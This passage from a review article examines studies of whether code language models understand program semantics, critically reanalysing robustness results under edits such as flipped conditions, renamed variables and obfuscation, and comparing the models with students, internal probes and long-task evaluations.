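In the second experiment, Hooda and colleagues applied their mutations to faulty programs and asked OctoCoder, a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, to fix them. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) had introduced both the model and the programs in *OctoPack*. They made the programs by putting a bug by hand into each of the 164 HumanEval solutions. In the first, for example, they removed a call to `abs`, which makes a number positive. The AME was 36% for shuffled names, 33% for flips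 and 15% for swaps. Hooda and colleagues took these results as a sign that the model lacked understanding in this task too.

However, OctoCoder repaired only 15% of the unmutated programs. That is about 25 programs if all 164 were included, so the 36% represents roughly ten changed results. The flip result must be based on even fewer, since HumanEval and MBPP together yielded only 103 flip pairs in the main experiment. Muennighoff and colleagues had measured a success rate twice as high, 30.4%, for the same model on the Python programs, and Hooda and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even the swap effect was about double StarCoder's in the main experiment, which may mean that OctoCoder's few successes were fragile to begin with.

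### The conclusion that models "lack understanding"

Hooda and colleagues conclude in the abstract that current models "lack understanding of concepts such as data flow and control flow". In the body of the paper, they write more mildly that the models "do not fully understand" the concepts.

The evidence on control flow supports the milder version. In their introduction, the researchers define understanding of control flow as indifference to the order of independent statements. The swap tests this, and most models had effects below 10% on it. The case for a lack of understanding therefore depends on flips. But a model that ignored conditions would write the same branches for both versions of a program and fail one version whenever the branches mattered, so its AME would be close to 100%. StarCoder's was 31%, even on CodeContests. Some of its passes may have come from code like `max(left,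 right)`, but most probably didn't. StarCoder seems to have used the condition often but unreliably.

The only evidence on data flow comes from Def-Use Break, which is subject to the uncertainty about random names. The introduction lists four concepts, including data types, but the experiments don't test data types and reach four by counting flips and swaps separately.

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, describe such tests more modestly, citing the 2024 study as one of several that examine whether a model can cope with a new representation of the same functionality. The results support that description. The code models of 2023 often solved a problem in one form and failed it in an equivalent one, especially when the edit inverted a condition. The published figures don't show how many of these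 changes in outcome were random or how many were improvements.

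## What later evidence of other kinds shows

Several later studies replaced completion with output prediction, in which a model is given a program and an input and predicts what the program returns. This avoids the objection that names are legitimate clues to what the author intended, because the output of a finished program follows from the code alone. If renaming changes the model's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

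### Predicting the output of an edited program

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) used 479 Python contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and the 800 short Python functions in CRUXEval, which were written by Code Llama. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), swapped `if` and `else` branches, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolled loops by moving the last one or two rounds outside. In the first version of the paper, they tested six open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters. In a 2026 revision, they raised the total to nine, including Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

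No edit lowered the accuracy of the six small models by more than 8 points, but results on many individual programs changed. Qwen2.5-Coder was right on 62% of LiveCodeBench both before and after renaming. It solved 20.9% of the programs only after renaming, so it must have solved about as many only before it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska attribute such changes to a reliance on syntax, but they didn't check how often a model's answer changes when it is given the same program twice.

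They also read the explanations that came with correct LiveCodeBench answers. In the first version, they judged the reasoning flawed in 61% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model, and in 13% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder. CodeGemma, for instance, correctly answered that "a" is not the acronym of "an" and "apple", but gave the acronym as "an apple". In the revision, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 did best on both accuracy and reasoning.

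The judging seems to have been lenient. In one published example judged to show sound reasoning, Llama 3.2 counted the whole numbers in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. It gave the correct total, 7, but listed only six numbers, omitting 3. It had also just been told that its previous answer, 8, was wrong. In several of the examples, the model gives its answer before the explanation, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

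Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval. Their structural edits swapped operands or blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, and inserted dead code. For renaming, they drew common names from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the program. These are the percentages of correct predictions for five of the models:

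| Model | Original | Structural edits | Renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro barely changed, but in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's revision, the strongest commercial models had some of the largest drops, up to 70 points.

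### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree even on the original, unedited CRUXEval programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report 86.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.8% for Gemini 3, whereas Spiess and colleagues report 99.24% for both. The 22-point gap for Gemini is several times larger than any effect of editing that Spiess and colleagues found on it. Something in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's set-up must have caused many of the failures they report. One possible cause is their prompt, which asked for an answer and an explanation within 1,000 tokens. Gemini also solved 14.4% of the CRUXEval programs only after a renaming, which is hard to explain if it couldn't follow them.

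The drop of 70 points probably has a simpler cause, which is that programs without a suitable loop were counted as failures. After loop unrolling, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were each correct on about 29% of LiveCodeBench. The revised paper counts the distinct programs that a model answered correctly, but does not report how many programs each edit could be applied to. Many programs have no loop that can be unrolled, just as many in the 2024 study had no `if`–`else` statement to flip. If unrolling applied to 29% of the programs and the rest counted as failures, a perfect model would fall 71 points, from 100% to 29%, while a model that started at 40% would fall about 28 points, to 12%. This would explain why the best models appeared the most fragile and why two of them ended up at the same figure.

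GPT-5.2's fall to 76% in the other study has a different problem, because changing the prompt alone lowered its score about as much. Spiess and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the model to track types and report any error the program raises. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.17% on unedited programs with their original inputs, down from 99.12% on the same 684 programs. Wrongly predicted errors accounted for only about 4% of the cases. GPT-5.2 therefore scored about 76% after structural edits, after renaming, and on unedited programs with the longer prompt, and 99% only on unedited programs with the shorter prompt.

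GPT-5.2 may have memorised the published benchmark, but a few added instructions should not have erased the answers. The first run may also have differed from the others in some setting. Current commercial models can reason in hidden text before answering, and default settings determine how much they do. Spiess and colleagues used the defaults, told the models not to output any extra information, and did not report how much hidden reasoning the models did. Little or no reasoning would explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on edited programs than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it more robust.

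In an example from the Oxford study, GPT-5.2 made an error when it answered before explaining. Asked for the largest product obtainable from −4, −5 and −4, it answered 80, then wrote an explanation that correctly gave the product of all three as −80. When told that 80 was wrong, it gave the right answer, 20.

The prompt's wording mattered even more when a program crashed. With the standard CRUXEval prompt, which does not mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. When the prompt said that errors were possible and gave an example, they reached 81% and 98%. Most of these failures came from how the models read the instructions rather than from an inability to follow the program.

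### Whether scale removes the sensitivity

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence that larger models can do worse, in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. They began programs with a line that swaps two built-in Python functions, such as `len` and `print`, so that all later code has to use each name for the other function. Models tended to continue as if the line were not there, and some became more confident in the wrong continuation as their size increased. This edit does change what the code means. The swap conflicts with how the names are used in the millions of files the model has seen, and a larger model has learned that usage better.

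In the 2024 study, larger models handled renaming better but, apart from GPT-4, did not clearly handle flips better. The newer results do not show a simple effect of size either. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, structural edits lowered the score of Nvidia's Nemotron by about 10 points at 7 billion parameters and 11 at 14 billion.

Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence that the sensitivity can nearly disappear. Spiess and colleagues also ran each of the 684 programs on ten new inputs. Gemini predicted all ten outputs correctly for 97% of the programs, and GPT-5.2 did so for 56%. Across all 14 models, average accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision (a loop step or a condition to check) to 34% on runs with more than 27. Only Gemini didn't do worse as the number of decisions rose. Even so, structural edits raised its error rate from 0.8% to 4.2%, and CRUXEval functions are far shorter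 than most software.

Models from late 2025 could thus follow short programs almost regardless of how they were written, at least under favourable settings. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026.

### Revising code after a review

Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, tested models on a task closer to a programmer's daily work. The model gets a Java method and a reviewer's comment, such as a request to check for a missing value, and has to revise the method. The researchers applied nine kinds of edit, five of them modelled on those in CACP, to methods from real GitHub reviews. Correct revisions fell by up to 45.3%, with the largest drop in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model given extra training for the task. The other models were a small T5, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, none newer than the end of 2024.

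Two of the researchers' choices make the drop look larger. For each model, they kept only the methods it had revised correctly at least once in ten attempts, so every model started at 100% and its score could only fall. It might have fallen even if the model had been retested on the same unedited methods. The main score also required the revision to match the expected text exactly. For example, one edit inserts an exception that can never occur, and a model that made the requested change but also deleted this useless code would fail.

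A looser score, Edit Match, accepts any revision that contains all the required changes. On the 464 methods that every model had originally solved, it fell by between 2.0% and 25.8%, depending on the model and the edit. These are the falls, in percent, for the three larger models:

| Edit | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handler around the method | 6.0 | 9.0 | 14.2 |
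| Exception that never occurs | 6.0 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Random names | 6.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Def-use break | 17.2 | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| If–else flip | 15.1 | 25.8 | 21.5 |

The edits in the top two rows can serve as the placebo that CACP lacked, because they add text but leave the original logic alone. Flips did more harm than either of these edits on all three models, so part of the flip effect seems to come from the inverted condition. For DeepSeek V3, though, the added text accounts for about two-thirds of the flip effect.

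The 2024 data left open whether Def-Use Break is hard only because it introduces a strange name. In the table, using random names throughout the method did much less damage than Def-Use Break, which adds a second variable and leaves the old one in place. This suggests that the models have difficulty with data flow, although the two edits did not apply to exactly the same methods.

Pirouzkhah and colleagues also found that the odds of an exact match were half as high when an edit fell inside the passage the reviewer had marked as when it came earlier in the method. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's exact-match score by 3 points on average but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 11.

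### Edits that a model wrote

The CACP group, now without Allamanis but joined by Chuangang Ren of Google, returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025). *Auto-SPT* describes the edits in earlier work, including the group's own, as simple and lacking in variety. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent new ones. The model saw five programs at a time and had to propose an edit that suited all five and differed from those already on the list. It then wrote scripts to carry out each edit. The researchers ran the scripts on 1,000 programs, checked the results with unit tests, and kept the script that most misled a clone detector, a model that judges whether two programs do the same thing.

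A clone detector scores the distance between two programs from 0 (same behaviour) to 1 (different behaviour). The researchers searched for the most damaging combination of edits over ten rounds. With four kinds of edit from ReCode, the detector CodeBERT put the original and edited programs at an average distance of 0.243. With Gemini's scripts for the same four kinds, the distance was 0.514, and with 20 new kinds it was 0.947. CodeBERT scored nearly all the pairs in this last group as behaving differently, although the original and edited programs passed the same tests.

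This study, like Jha's earlier one with Henkel, was a search for the worst case, and it targeted models that compare programs. It does not measure how often a current code model would fail on ordinary code. The targeted models were also much smaller than the model that wrote the edits.

Gemini's part in the experiment is also evidence about understanding. To write a script that restructures programs it has not seen, a model has to work out which changes preserve their behaviour. Gemini did this for 20 kinds of edit, many of them elaborate, such as turning a program's steps into a queue that runs later, but it needed the tests to do so. Its best renaming script worked on 760 of the 1,000 programs, compared with 989 for ReCode's hand-written one. The selection favoured disruptive scripts as well as correct ones, which may explain some of the difference.

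### People and obfuscated code

Programmers also have trouble with code that someone has rewritten to be confusing. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions in five versions. "Flattened" control flow means that a tool has cut the function into pieces and added a dispatcher that decides which piece runs next. The results below, in percent correct, include the two strongest of the seven models, both released in 2025:

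| Version | Students | DeepSeek R1 distilled 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Meaningless names | 38.7 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Flattened control flow | 34.2 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Meaningless names and flattening | 31.1 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Misleading names lowered the two models' scores by 11 to 12 points and the students' by 2. Meaningless names made almost no difference to the models, so they evidently didn't need the clues in good names, but false clues still misled them. In the 2024 study, too, shuffled names generally hurt performance more than random ones.

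Le and colleagues emphasise that the most experienced students improved with misleading names, from 40% to 56%. These percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, so the improvement could easily be chance. Overall, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 31.1%, which fits 53 correct answers out of 131 and 37 out of 119, but these are also too few answers to be sure of the size of the effect. The students got most of the original functions wrong, and nobody would conclude from this that they had no concept of a loop. A model's failures on rewritten programs do not justify that conclusion either, unless they are much more frequent than the students' failures or of a different kind.

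### Evidence from inside a model

All these experiments test understanding through a model's answers. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) examines a model's internal activity instead. Jin and Rinard trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the model never saw the states in between. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover those intermediate states from the model's internal activity as the model wrote a program. As the language model's training progressed, both the probe and the model's programs became more accurate.

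A probe might work out the robot's position itself from the commands in the text. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant and trained new probes to recover the states under the altered meanings. These probes did worse, which suggests that the model's activity carried information about the commands' original meanings. Predicting the next token can therefore lead a model to track a program's state. The experiment used a toy language and a model made for the purpose, so it does not establish that StarCoder or GPT-5.2 tracks Python variables, or that either would continue to do so after a confusing edit.

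### Long software tasks

Models released in 2026 have mainly shown their ability on whole software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that publicly available models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the horizon on METR's largely software tasks had been about an hour.

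A model that sometimes fails when a condition is inverted could still complete long tasks if it corrects most of its mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, it will complete the task in about 0.6% of attempts. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and it will succeed in about 61% of attempts.

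A model working as an agent can make such repairs because it can run its code and read the result. StarCoder could not do this under CACP. A single test would have exposed its mistake in `max_path_sum`, and an agent could then have looked for the cause. A model can therefore succeed on long tasks despite a fair number of misreadings, as long as something exposes them. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and a model working on them can often check its own progress. But if an agent misread a condition in a branch that no test reaches, it would get no sign of the mistake.
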